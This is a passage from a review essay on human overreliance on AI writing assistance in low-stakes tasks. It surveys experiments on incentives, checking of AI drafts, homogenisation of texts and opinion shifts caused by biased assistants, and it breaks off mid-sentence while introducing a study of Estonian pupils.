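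People have an immediate reason to compare several versions of an important text. Low-stakes tasks may be the best place to explore, but they may also be where people feel the least need to. We cannot tell from theory alone whether low stakes do more to encourage exploring or to discourage it.

### The case for not bothering

Someone who sends unimportant AI drafts after a quick skim may be managing their time well. If a manager carefully reads 200 emails at a minute each, she spends 200 minutes. About ten will contain flaws, and if each flawed email would take 10 minutes to deal with after it was sent, catching them all would save her about 100 minutes. Even if she could fix every flaw instantly, checking would take about 100 minutes more than it saved.

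Advice to check everything ignores how the costs of routine checking add up. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that most research on trusting and verifying AI has paid less attention to these cumulative costs and has focused on high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. Even in academic work, selective checking can make sense. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to verify every reference that a model generates from memory. When a tool extracts information directly from a paper, checking a 25% sample is enough for most purposes under the course's guidelines.

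Not exploring can be sensible too. AI companies replace their models often, so a trick that takes half an hour to find may stop working before it has saved half an hour. Other users publish what they discover, and the manager can wait for a colleague to tell her about it. Satisficing is easy to defend in such cases. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) gives the example of choosing a restaurant, where gathering more information may take more effort than a better choice is worth. The essay describes the same reasoning as unpersuasive for life-and-death decisions.

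Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that a writer who leaves a draft unedited may have made a considered decision to do so. They also say that accepting a correct but merely adequate answer is not, strictly speaking, overreliance. The minutes saved on delivery emails can go into writing that matters more. On this view, critics should not diagnose overreliance from a mediocre email without considering the writer's decision to accept it.

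This is a strong defence of skimming a single delivery email, but a weaker defence of skimming as a general policy, because rare disasters can make checking worthwhile. Suppose 49 in 50 flaws waste 10 minutes each, but one in 50 wastes 600. The average loss from a flaw is then 21.8 minutes, just above the 20 needed to justify a one-minute check. Someone could send hundreds of emails without encountering the 600-minute flaw, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that checking was a waste of time.

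The defence also covers only the writer's interests. If a muddled notice wastes ten minutes for each of 40 readers, and there is a 5% chance that the notice is muddled, the group loses an average of 20 minutes in total. A one-minute check would be well worthwhile for the group, even if the writer gains nothing from it.

Lost practice is harder to quantify. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic systems did the routine work and people took over when something went wrong. Skills decline without use, and people develop working knowledge of a process only by controlling it and seeing the results. The operators therefore lost the practice they needed for emergencies, which were harder than the routine work. Bainbridge feared that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual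 control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Lee and colleagues apply the argument to generative AI, where routine tasks may give people the practice in judgement they need for unusual ones. But the comparison with a power plant is limited, because an operator may have to act within minutes, whereas a manager whose writing skills have weakened can usually take longer over an important letter or ask a colleague to read it.

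Bainbridge also thought people were bad at supervising reliable machines. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. If reading AI drafts is similar, a more reliable tool would produce fewer flaws, but readers would also be less likely to notice them. A one-minute check that once caught half the flaws might then catch only a tenth.

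### How the predictions differ

Most of these accounts would lead one to expect a manager to send the first passable draft of a delivery email. They differ about what would change her behaviour:

| Account | What should change behaviour | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Costlier errors or easier checks lead to more checking, and more tasks ahead lead to more exploring | The stakes of one task, when exploring only saves time |
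| Satisficing, one task at a time | A higher standard for an acceptable text | The number of similar tasks ahead |
| Paradox of the active user | Time set aside for learning, with no work to finish | Knowing that better methods exist |
| Learning traps | Seeing good results from features one has given up on | More practice with familiar features |
| Drafts as defaults | Writing down one's own points before seeing a draft | More versions based on the first draft |
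| Ironies of automation | Long runs of good drafts weaken checking, and writing without the tool preserves skill | Wanting to stay alert |
| Cheap failure | Lower stakes lead to more unusual requests | Stakes, when people can discard failures unseen |

An experiment could separate several of these explanations by independently varying how much each email matters and how many emails participants expect to write. If people explore mainly to save time and correctly weigh the effort against the benefits, they should explore more when they expect to write 200 emails instead of one, even if each email matters little. If they consider each email separately, the number of emails should have no effect, although a larger reward for quality might. If neither change has an effect, the researchers could show some participants what the features they hadn't used can produce. Participants who then started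 using those features would probably have been in a learning trap, while those who were impressed but still didn't use them would look more like Carroll and Rosson's active users.

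## Experiments that change what is at stake

If low stakes make people overrely on AI, raising the stakes should make them more careful. Researchers have tested this mainly by paying people for good work and recording what they do with the AI's output. Rewards usually led participants to accept less of the output, though many still followed bad advice. In one small experiment, higher stakes increased overreliance. Few of the experiments measured whether people explored what the tools could do, and only three involved writing.

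### Rewarding originality instead of quality

The closest test on writing tasks comes from two experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan had 200 people write a short story of 250 to 350 words, and another 400 write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each experiment, half the participants wrote alone, and half had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini next to their text editor. Those with the chatbot had to send it at least one request but could ignore what it wrote.

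The researchers also varied what would earn a bonus. Half the participants competed on originality, and only the most original, at most the top quarter, could win anything. The other half could earn a bonus for technical quality, which for stories meant clear organisation and correct grammar. Pitch writers in this group received a $4 fee and could earn another $2 for full marks or $1 for slightly lower marks, regardless of how well others did.

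To find out how much AI text survived into the final version, Jo and Raghavan measured adoption by matching runs of consecutive words. Their software took each run of n words in the final text and looked for it in the chatbot's replies. A match counted as the AI's unless the same words were already in the request that produced the reply, because then the participant had written them first. Adoption is the share of runs that count:

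A = (runs of n words that came from the AI) / (all runs of n words)

They set n at 10 for stories and 3 for pitches. Short texts need short runs. For example, a 12-word sentence contains ten runs of three words and three runs of ten words. If the writer changes one word in the middle of an AI sentence, three of the short runs stop matching, and adoption falls from 1 to 0.7. But all three of the long runs stop matching, so adoption measured with them falls to zero even though the AI wrote 11 of the 12 words. Neither run length catches paraphrases, so the researchers also compared the meanings of sentences. The results correlated closely with those from matching words.

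Most people with the chatbot kept either a great deal of its text or very little, and more of them kept little when the bonus rewarded originality. Among pitch writers, median adoption was 0.67 when the bonus rewarded originality and 0.87 when it rewarded technical quality. The typical pitch was still largely AI text, even when its writer had a financial reason to be original. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests of how varied the texts were.

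Those tests used seven models that turn a text into numbers representing its meaning or style. On six of the seven, pitches written with AI were significantly more varied when originality was rewarded. Stories were also more varied on most measures, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The story experiment had only 50 people in each group, half as many as in the pitch experiment.

People who wrote alone also produced somewhat more varied pitches when originality was rewarded, so only part of the gain came from using AI differently. After allowing for this, the reward offset between 66% and 79% of the AI's homogenising effect on four of the measures, but only 8% and 28% on two that were meant to capture style. All these figures have wide margins of error. Jo and Raghavan suggest that earlier studies may have overstated how much AI makes texts alike, because they gave participants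 little reason to stand out.

Both groups seem to have adjusted their reliance on the chatbot to suit their aims, so the experiment does not show that rewarding originality cured overreliance. AI help raised the technical quality of the texts, as graded by another AI model, so people who earned their bonus for quality had good reason to keep most of the chatbot's draft. Those who earned it for originality had good reason to rewrite the draft, and their texts scored slightly lower on quality.

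The experiment also changed what the researchers rewarded, but not how much was at stake. One group competed for a few prizes, while everyone in the other group could win. It is unclear which group had more to gain, since a scarce prize may be larger but is harder to win. Everyone could earn a bonus, so there was no low-stakes group for comparison.

### More time on prompts, little to show for it

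Jo and Raghavan saved every request to the chatbot and a copy of each text every five seconds, so their data can be used to study exploration as well as reliance. Story writers who had to be original spent up to 50% more time composing their requests than those who had to show technical quality. Some may have been working out how to make the chatbot write less generically, while others may have just typed longer instructions. Either way, their stories did not become proportionately more varied, and the first full drafts they got from the chatbot were about as similar to one another as the other group's.

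Pitch writers put hardly any extra effort into their requests when originality paid, but their pitches were much more varied. The researchers conclude that most of the variety came from people's own editing. The story experiment is consistent with this, since the two groups' texts began to diverge only about 12 minutes in, when many people had moved from requesting drafts to editing them.

The requests were fairly conventional. More than four in five people asked for at least one complete draft. Story writers sent an average of 3.6 requests and pitch writers 3.1, although the software allowed 15. Of the story writers' requests, 38% were for edits, 30% were for a whole story, and 14% were for the chatbot's opinion or help with the plot. As in the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, participants each had one text to write and a time limit, so they had little reason to learn a technique for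 later.

People who kept little AI text had usually tried the tool. In the story experiment, they sent just under three requests on average and spent about three minutes writing them. Some said afterwards that the drafts were poor or sounded computer-generated. One, a novelist, objected to AI in creative writing on principle. Low adoption can therefore follow from a fair trial of the tool or from a decision made beforehand, and researchers cannot tell which from an adoption score alone.

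Experience with AI did not seem to teach people better methods. On a scale from 0 to 4, story writers with above-median adoption rated their familiarity with AI writing tools at 1.84, compared with 1.26 for the rest. For pitch writers, the figures were 2.14 and 1.68. Experienced users sent more requests and more often asked the chatbot to revise part of a text. But when the researchers read the requests, they found no substantial difference in sophistication.

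We would expect this if people settle into a routine that works and stop looking for others. However, the study didn't assign participants their years of experience. People who like AI text are likely to use AI more often and keep more of what it writes, and experienced users may have wanted something the study didn't measure, such as a decent story with little effort.

### Larger rewards for good writing

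An older experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), did vary how much writers could earn for quality. Noy and Zhang recruited about 450 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email, which were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Half got access to ChatGPT before the second task. People in the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used it.

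The experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, describes three randomly assigned pay schemes. Two-fifths of participants would earn $1 for each grade point. Another two-fifths would earn the same plus $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, so improving a text from a 5 to a 6 would be worth $1 to the first group and $4 to the second. The remaining fifth would have to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task.

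Overall, access to ChatGPT cut the time people took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Noy and Zhang describe the results as "virtually identical" under the two main pay schemes. People who could win an extra $3 saved about as much time as the others, but they would probably have saved less if they had spent time scrutinising the draft.

Many did not scrutinise ChatGPT's output much. A third of those offered the tool said they had submitted its first output unedited, though an early version of the paper put this at 68%. Another 53% said they had edited the output, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. The editing did not seem to help, as people who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than its raw output did, even when they could win the $3.

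This counts somewhat against the idea that people neglect AI drafts because too little depends on them, but there are other possible explanations. If editing does not raise the grade, a larger reward for the grade is no reason to edit. The tasks also did not require precise facts, so an invented detail would probably not have hurt the writer. In terms of the inequality pL > c, the extra $3 raised the reward for a good text but did not much increase L, the loss from the kind of flaw a check would find.

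Even the lower-paid group could earn up to $14 on top of a $10 fee, so the experiment compared high stakes with somewhat higher stakes, whereas the conjecture is about tasks where almost nothing depends on the result. Most participants had also never used ChatGPT before, and they used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete.

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned writers a high-stakes or low-stakes text and then measured how carefully they checked an AI draft or how much they explored the tool.

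### Paying people to resist wrong answers

Experiments outside writing have varied the stakes more directly. Their tasks have right answers, so researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer from an AI. These counts are good evidence about overreliance, but researchers can learn little from them about whether people have tried to find out what the tool can do.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, which participants had no way of knowing.

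In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI.

The other three experiments added stakes for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. One experiment explained this rule only at the start, while the other two repeated it with every question. The last also displayed the AI's answer automatically, as some writing tools do with their suggestions.

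| Experiment and outcome | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once: declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Rule explained once: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Rule repeated: declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Rule repeated: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| AI answer always shown: declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| AI answer always shown: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

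Stakes made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, but they were still far less accurate than people without it. In the two experiments with repeated reminders, the stakes narrowed this gap by about a third. In the experiment with a single explanation, the gap barely narrowed, because people without AI improved almost as much.

The remaining overreliance cost people money under the experiment's payment rule. When the rule appeared with every question and people could consult the AI, they got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost only half a cent per question, mostly because they were more likely to leave a question unanswered when they didn't know the answer.

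Stakes also made people ask for advice less often. Average requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six when the researchers explained the rule once, and from 5.27 to 4.53 when they repeated it. Asking was free, so someone who trusted the AI should have consulted it more when a right answer earned money. The fall suggests that some people already doubted the AI but acted on those doubts only when something depended on the answer. This is close to what Li and colleagues had in mind, although Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for answers elsewhere.

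The sums were tiny, and larger ones might have had more effect. The film questions paid up to 60 cents in total, which was more than the basic fee of 30 pence, but few people would work hard for either. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), an experiment on proofreading without AI, people found an average of 1.4 more typing errors for each extra dollar of bonus. Very small bonuses had no effect, and raising bonuses that were already large added little. Losing a customer or looking foolish in front of a manager might matter much more than a small payment, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test such consequences.

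In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) offered larger payments for solving reasoning puzzles. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, letting it replace their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, people scored 25 percentage points higher than those without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave treat this pattern as the mark of cognitive surrender. It is not conclusive, because someone who checked a wrong answer and missed the mistake would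 produce the same pattern as someone who never checked.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learnt after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, those with payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without. The group with payment and feedback also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling good answers from bad and not just more suspicious.

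Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 50 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. Payment and feedback reduced this gap only to 44 points.

We cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to the stakes. Payment gives people a reason to think, but feedback also shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes, which they might otherwise never discover. Separating the two effects would require a group that received payment without feedback. Some of the improvement also had nothing to do with resisting AI, because accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot. That gain was larger than the rise from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong.

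Everyday writing rarely gets feedback like this, so an office manager who cares a lot about her email may still not learn that the AI invented a detail in it.

Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure, which is easy to confuse with low stakes. With 30 seconds per puzzle, participants who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% when they had no limit. With the limit, they solved fewer puzzles correctly, but there was no reliable sign that hurrying made them less discerning about the advice.

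### When effort goes to the wrong place

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the link between stakes and reliance as a formula. Someone who wants to maximise their reward, and who knows how good they and the AI are, should accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the person would be right without it. γ is the reward for a right answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the effort of working out the answer, measured in money.

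Suppose someone would be right 80% of the time and the AI 70% of the time, and the effort of working out an answer is as bad for them as losing 2 pence. If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 pence, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.8 − 2/10, or 60%, so the person should accept it. If they add up to 40 pence, the threshold is 75%, and the person should do the work. At 20 pence, the two choices are equally good. On this account, even a perfectly rational person will rely on an AI less accurate than they are when the stakes are low enough, although one could argue that this isn't overreliance, because saving the effort serves their aims.

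The experiment did not vary the stakes in the formula independently, however. Instead, it paid people extra for working out the answer themselves. Each of 180 participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose either to accept that answer or to pick one from a list of 16. All three pay schemes had the same maximum of £1.80:

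| Pay scheme | Pay for accepting a correct AI answer | Pay for correctly solving it oneself | Share accepted without solving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photo | 3p | 6p | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI is unsure | 3p | 9p with the bonus, 3p without | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but accuracy barely changed, partly because participants also accepted less good advice. When every photo carried a bonus, acceptance fell from 73% to 30% on photos where the AI did better than humans, so participants had partly replaced overreliance with underreliance.

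Another reason is that some people only pretended to solve the photos. They declined the AI's answer, then picked the same answer from the list to collect the bonus, as several explained afterwards. Holstein and colleagues found such matches at a rate of 45.4% when every photo carried a bonus and 17.3% when none did. Some matches were surely genuine, since a person who solves a photo correctly will agree with an AI that is also right. But part of the measured fall in reliance must come from people who declined the AI's answer and then used it anyway.

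The targeted bonus worked better on photos where humans did better than the AI, raising accuracy from about 50% to 57%. The bonus also made the task more mentally demanding, and people got through fewer photos.

In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), higher stakes made people work longer and rely on the AI less wisely. Participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease from X-rays of virtual creatures called Blockies, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong about 12 of the 40 images. The low-stakes group heard that the disease was mild and that their £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group heard that it was life-threatening and that they would lose some or all of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

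With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate. They were also more likely to give a wrong diagnosis when the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, the longer people thought, the more likely they were to keep a correct diagnosis that the AI wrongly disagreed with. Higher stakes weakened or reversed the benefit of thinking longer. Johnson suggests that people found their own judgements hard to verify and deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps because doing so let them share the responsibility.

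This result warrants caution. After exclusions, only 52 people remained, 24 in one group and 28 in the other, and the difference in overreliance was small to medium. The two groups rated the importance of the diagnoses about equally, with a median of 5 out of 5 in each, so it is unclear whether the stakes felt higher to one group. The researcher also changed both the accuracy target and the size of the bonus. A 90% target is hard to reach when the AI is right 70% of the time, and people who feared missing the target may have behaved differently from people who only had more money to gain.

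If the result is real, it may depend on how easily people can check the AI's answer. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could check a route by tracing it. Participants judging the Blockies had no such check. They had to weigh several subtle symptoms against a confident recommendation, and thinking more may only have made them less sure.

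An email contains both kinds of problem. If a mistake would have worse consequences for the office manager, she will probably catch more wrong dates. But caring more about the tone might lead her either to rewrite the email herself or to ask the AI whether it sounds all right.

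## Experiments on side effects that writers overlook

Even an AI draft with no mistakes can have effects its user never asked for, such as making her text resemble everyone else's, making her sound surer than she is, or shifting her own opinion. Li and colleagues suggested that people care less about such effects when little depends on the text. But an office manager who sends a grovelling email may not have noticed its tone. In that case, pointing it out might be enough to change what she does, whereas it would change nothing if she had noticed the tone and thought it didn't matter, as the low-stakes explanation predicts.

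### Traces of the AI in people's own words

People can take things from an AI suggestion without copying it. Welzel and Vincent tried to measure this with 47 people, who read a short story by O. Henry about a wanted man and his old friend, a policeman. Each participant wrote an analysis of the wanted man's behaviour and a new version of the final scene, one with an AI suggestion and the other without. The suggestion was a finished paragraph for the analysis and an outline for the scene.

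Texts about the same story share some words anyway, so the researchers also compared each suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it. Higher scores mean a closer match, and the maximum is 1:

| Match with the suggestion | Analysis, not shown | Analysis, shown | Scene, not shown | Scene, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
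| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

The wording score is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. If a participant's analysis and the suggestion each used 100 different words, a rise from 0.104 to 0.128 would mean that the two texts shared about 23 words instead of 19, so few people can have copied much. The sentiment score, which compares how positive or negative the sentences are, doubled in the analysis task and was the only score that rose significantly in both tasks. The wording and structure scores rose significantly only in the analysis task, and the meaning score did not rise significantly in either. Welzel and Vincent ran many tests on a small sample and treat the results as exploratory.

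The finished answer appeared to influence people more than the outline did, but the two were given for different tasks, so the researchers could not tell whether the form of help or the task made the difference. Influence was also harder to detect in the scene, because a writer can follow an outline point by point, in the policeman's voice, and share hardly any words with it.

Most participants knew that the AI had influenced them. Of the 47, 37 said they had used the suggestion, and 28 said they would have written something different without it. Those who used it mostly said it gave them a sense of direction, while ten mentioned wording or paraphrasing. More people reported using the outline (22) than the finished answer (15), although the finished answer left clearer traces. Some people may have absorbed parts of the answer without realising it, or an outline may be easy to use but hard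 to detect. The researchers did not directly compare what each person reported with how closely their text matched the suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many writers underestimated the AI's influence.

### Texts that grow more alike

Writers can't easily notice homogenisation because they usually see only their own text. The manager can tell that her email is stiff, but not that forty other customers have sent the supplier nearly the same three paragraphs.

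Several experiments from before 2025, including one by Doshi and Hauser, found that writing with AI help was less varied across people. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He, summarised in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the AI model's suggestions were. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reported that the common style was Western, so writers from other cultures have more to lose.

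Later models still have this effect. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-seven relied on it heavily, using it to generate roughly 40% or more of their text. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays clustered tightly in an area that contained none of the essays written without AI. The other 28 used the chatbot lightly, for example to look things up or get advice, or didn't use it at all. Their essays were about as varied as those of people who had no access.

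The share of essays that took no side was also 69% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI.

Compared with people who had no AI, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people notice a side effect and don't mind. It covers only voice and creativity, though, and someone can notice that an essay doesn't sound like her without realising that it no longer expresses her opinion.

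The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People who don't care about their voice in a paid essay may use it more, which would fit the low-stakes explanation well. People with no firm view on money and happiness may also be more likely both to use the chatbot heavily and to write a neutral essay, in which case the chatbot did not change their position.

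Editing assistance had few drawbacks in the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, but it may do more harm than that result suggests. Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments, and compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions. The students' changes were small and varied, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction as one another, even when asked only to correct the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the models still removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and used at least 40% more adjectives.

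One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. After a grammar edit by Claude Haiku, the essay said that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, and that America was therefore not ready. The edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed. The students never saw these edits, so we don't know how many they would have caught, but someone who asks for a grammar check has little reason to reread the result to check its meaning.

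People can resist homogenisation when they have a reason to, as Jo and Raghavan's pitch writers did when originality earned a bonus.

### Suggestions that shift opinions

The best-known experiment on how AI writing assistance affects opinions is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

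People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue its side in their posts. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, whether the assistant favoured or opposed social media.

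Few participants noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Among those who probably agreed with the assistant to begin with, only 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who probably disagreed, 30% noticed, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

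Lack of effort explains part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the assistant shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. The second shift is still sizeable, given that those people had ample time to write five sentences. Participants chose how long to spend, so those who hurried may have differed in other ways, such as having weaker opinions.

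*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up with some of the same researchers, covered more contentious subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text, according to a Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

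*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why careful people miss this. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they saw. A writer can judge every suggestion honestly and still produce a one-sided text, because she never considers the arguments the assistant left out. Higher stakes would help only if they led her to look for those arguments, rather than just read each suggestion more carefully.

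All these assistants were deliberately slanted, so the experiments show what a biased tool can do but don't measure how far ordinary tools shift people's views. Most low-stakes writing, such as an email about a delivery, also expresses no opinion that a tool could shift. Science News makes this point about a "banal email". However, Sterling Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, notes in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that similar suggestions already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media. A person who gets used to accepting suggestions in emails may also accept them in a post about the death penalty.

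### Changes that writers approve but say they don't want

AI models without hidden instructions also change how a writer comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then wrote another version, based on the writer's paragraph, bullet points or rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. Writers edited this version until they felt it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

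The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes. Some of the changes they got were welcome and others were not:

| How the AI version came across | Change in readers' ratings (0 to 100 scale) | Writers' tolerance of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in its politics | +4.5 | 35.0 |

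The AI versions also made writers seem more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three. Across twenty ratings, the average change was 10.2 points when the model started from bullet points and a smaller 6.0 when it had the writer's full paragraph to improve.

Writers did little to undo these effects. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases, they said one reason was that it reflected their opinion better.

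That preference doesn't fit well with the idea that people accept AI text mainly to save effort, because the writers had already written their own paragraph and choosing the AI's version saved them no effort. Low stakes could still explain why they edited so little, since editing takes work and nothing depended on the result.

Some side effects also benefit the writer. In a follow-up experiment, readers received 20 pence and could entrust some of it to a paragraph's author, who might return a share. They entrusted about 1.6 pence more to authors who had used AI. A writer who notices that the AI has made her sound more trustworthy has no selfish reason to object, even if it misleads her readers.

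### Telling writers about the side effects

If writers would object to sounding more extreme but don't realise that AI has this effect, a warning should help. Röttger and colleagues tested this with another 669 writers. Some saw a pop-up message warning, for example, that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Others saw a message about welcome effects such as clarity, or about both welcome and unwelcome effects, and a control group saw no message. Writers had to acknowledge the message before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions.

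In the control group, writers edited about 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 58% of the time. The warnings did not significantly change either figure, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of these side effects is unlikely to explain why people prefer AI writing.

The experiment is weaker evidence against ignorance as an explanation than it seems, because the pop-ups described only a general tendency. A writer can believe that AI often exaggerates people's views without noticing that it has exaggerated hers. An average change of 4.5 points out of 100 would be hard to spot in a single paragraph. A better test would show writers how readers rated both the writer's original paragraph and the AI's version.

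A third experiment suggests that writers make a trade-off. The researchers had a model write several drafts and used software to pick the one whose political stance seemed closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI version, from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen drafts sounded less clear and confident. Writers seem to like clarity and confidence, which tend to come with exaggeration. A writer who accepts a side effect she dislikes to get a clearer text still cares about it, and she might make the same choice in an important document.

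According to Particle.news, warnings about biased suggestions did not meaningfully reduce how much the suggestions shifted people's attitudes in experiments on the death penalty and other issues.

The low-stakes explanation predicts failures like these. A warning makes a flaw seem more likely but no more harmful, so checking may still not be worth the effort. But warnings would also fail if they were too vague, or if writers couldn't see the problem however hard they looked. Low stakes may even be why people don't notice the problem, because someone who expects to lose nothing won't read closely enough to find out whether that's true.

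Researchers could separate these possibilities by warning people about the effect in two texts, one important and one unimportant. If people then changed only the important text, stakes would be part of the explanation. If they changed neither, they probably couldn't see the effect or preferred the text that way. None of these experiments made this comparison, although Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake might edit more.

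### Warnings about wrong answers

Warnings about mistakes can make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The pupils worked on eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and four of the answers were wrong. They accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers, and only two pupils rejected all four. The errors were fairly obvious. In one puzzle, ChatGPT treated a clock that was five minutes fast as five minutes slow, and half the pupils accepted its answer.

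Before starting, 19 of the pupils had spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 had read a short general description. Puppart (2025), in *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, gives the results for each group in Estonian:

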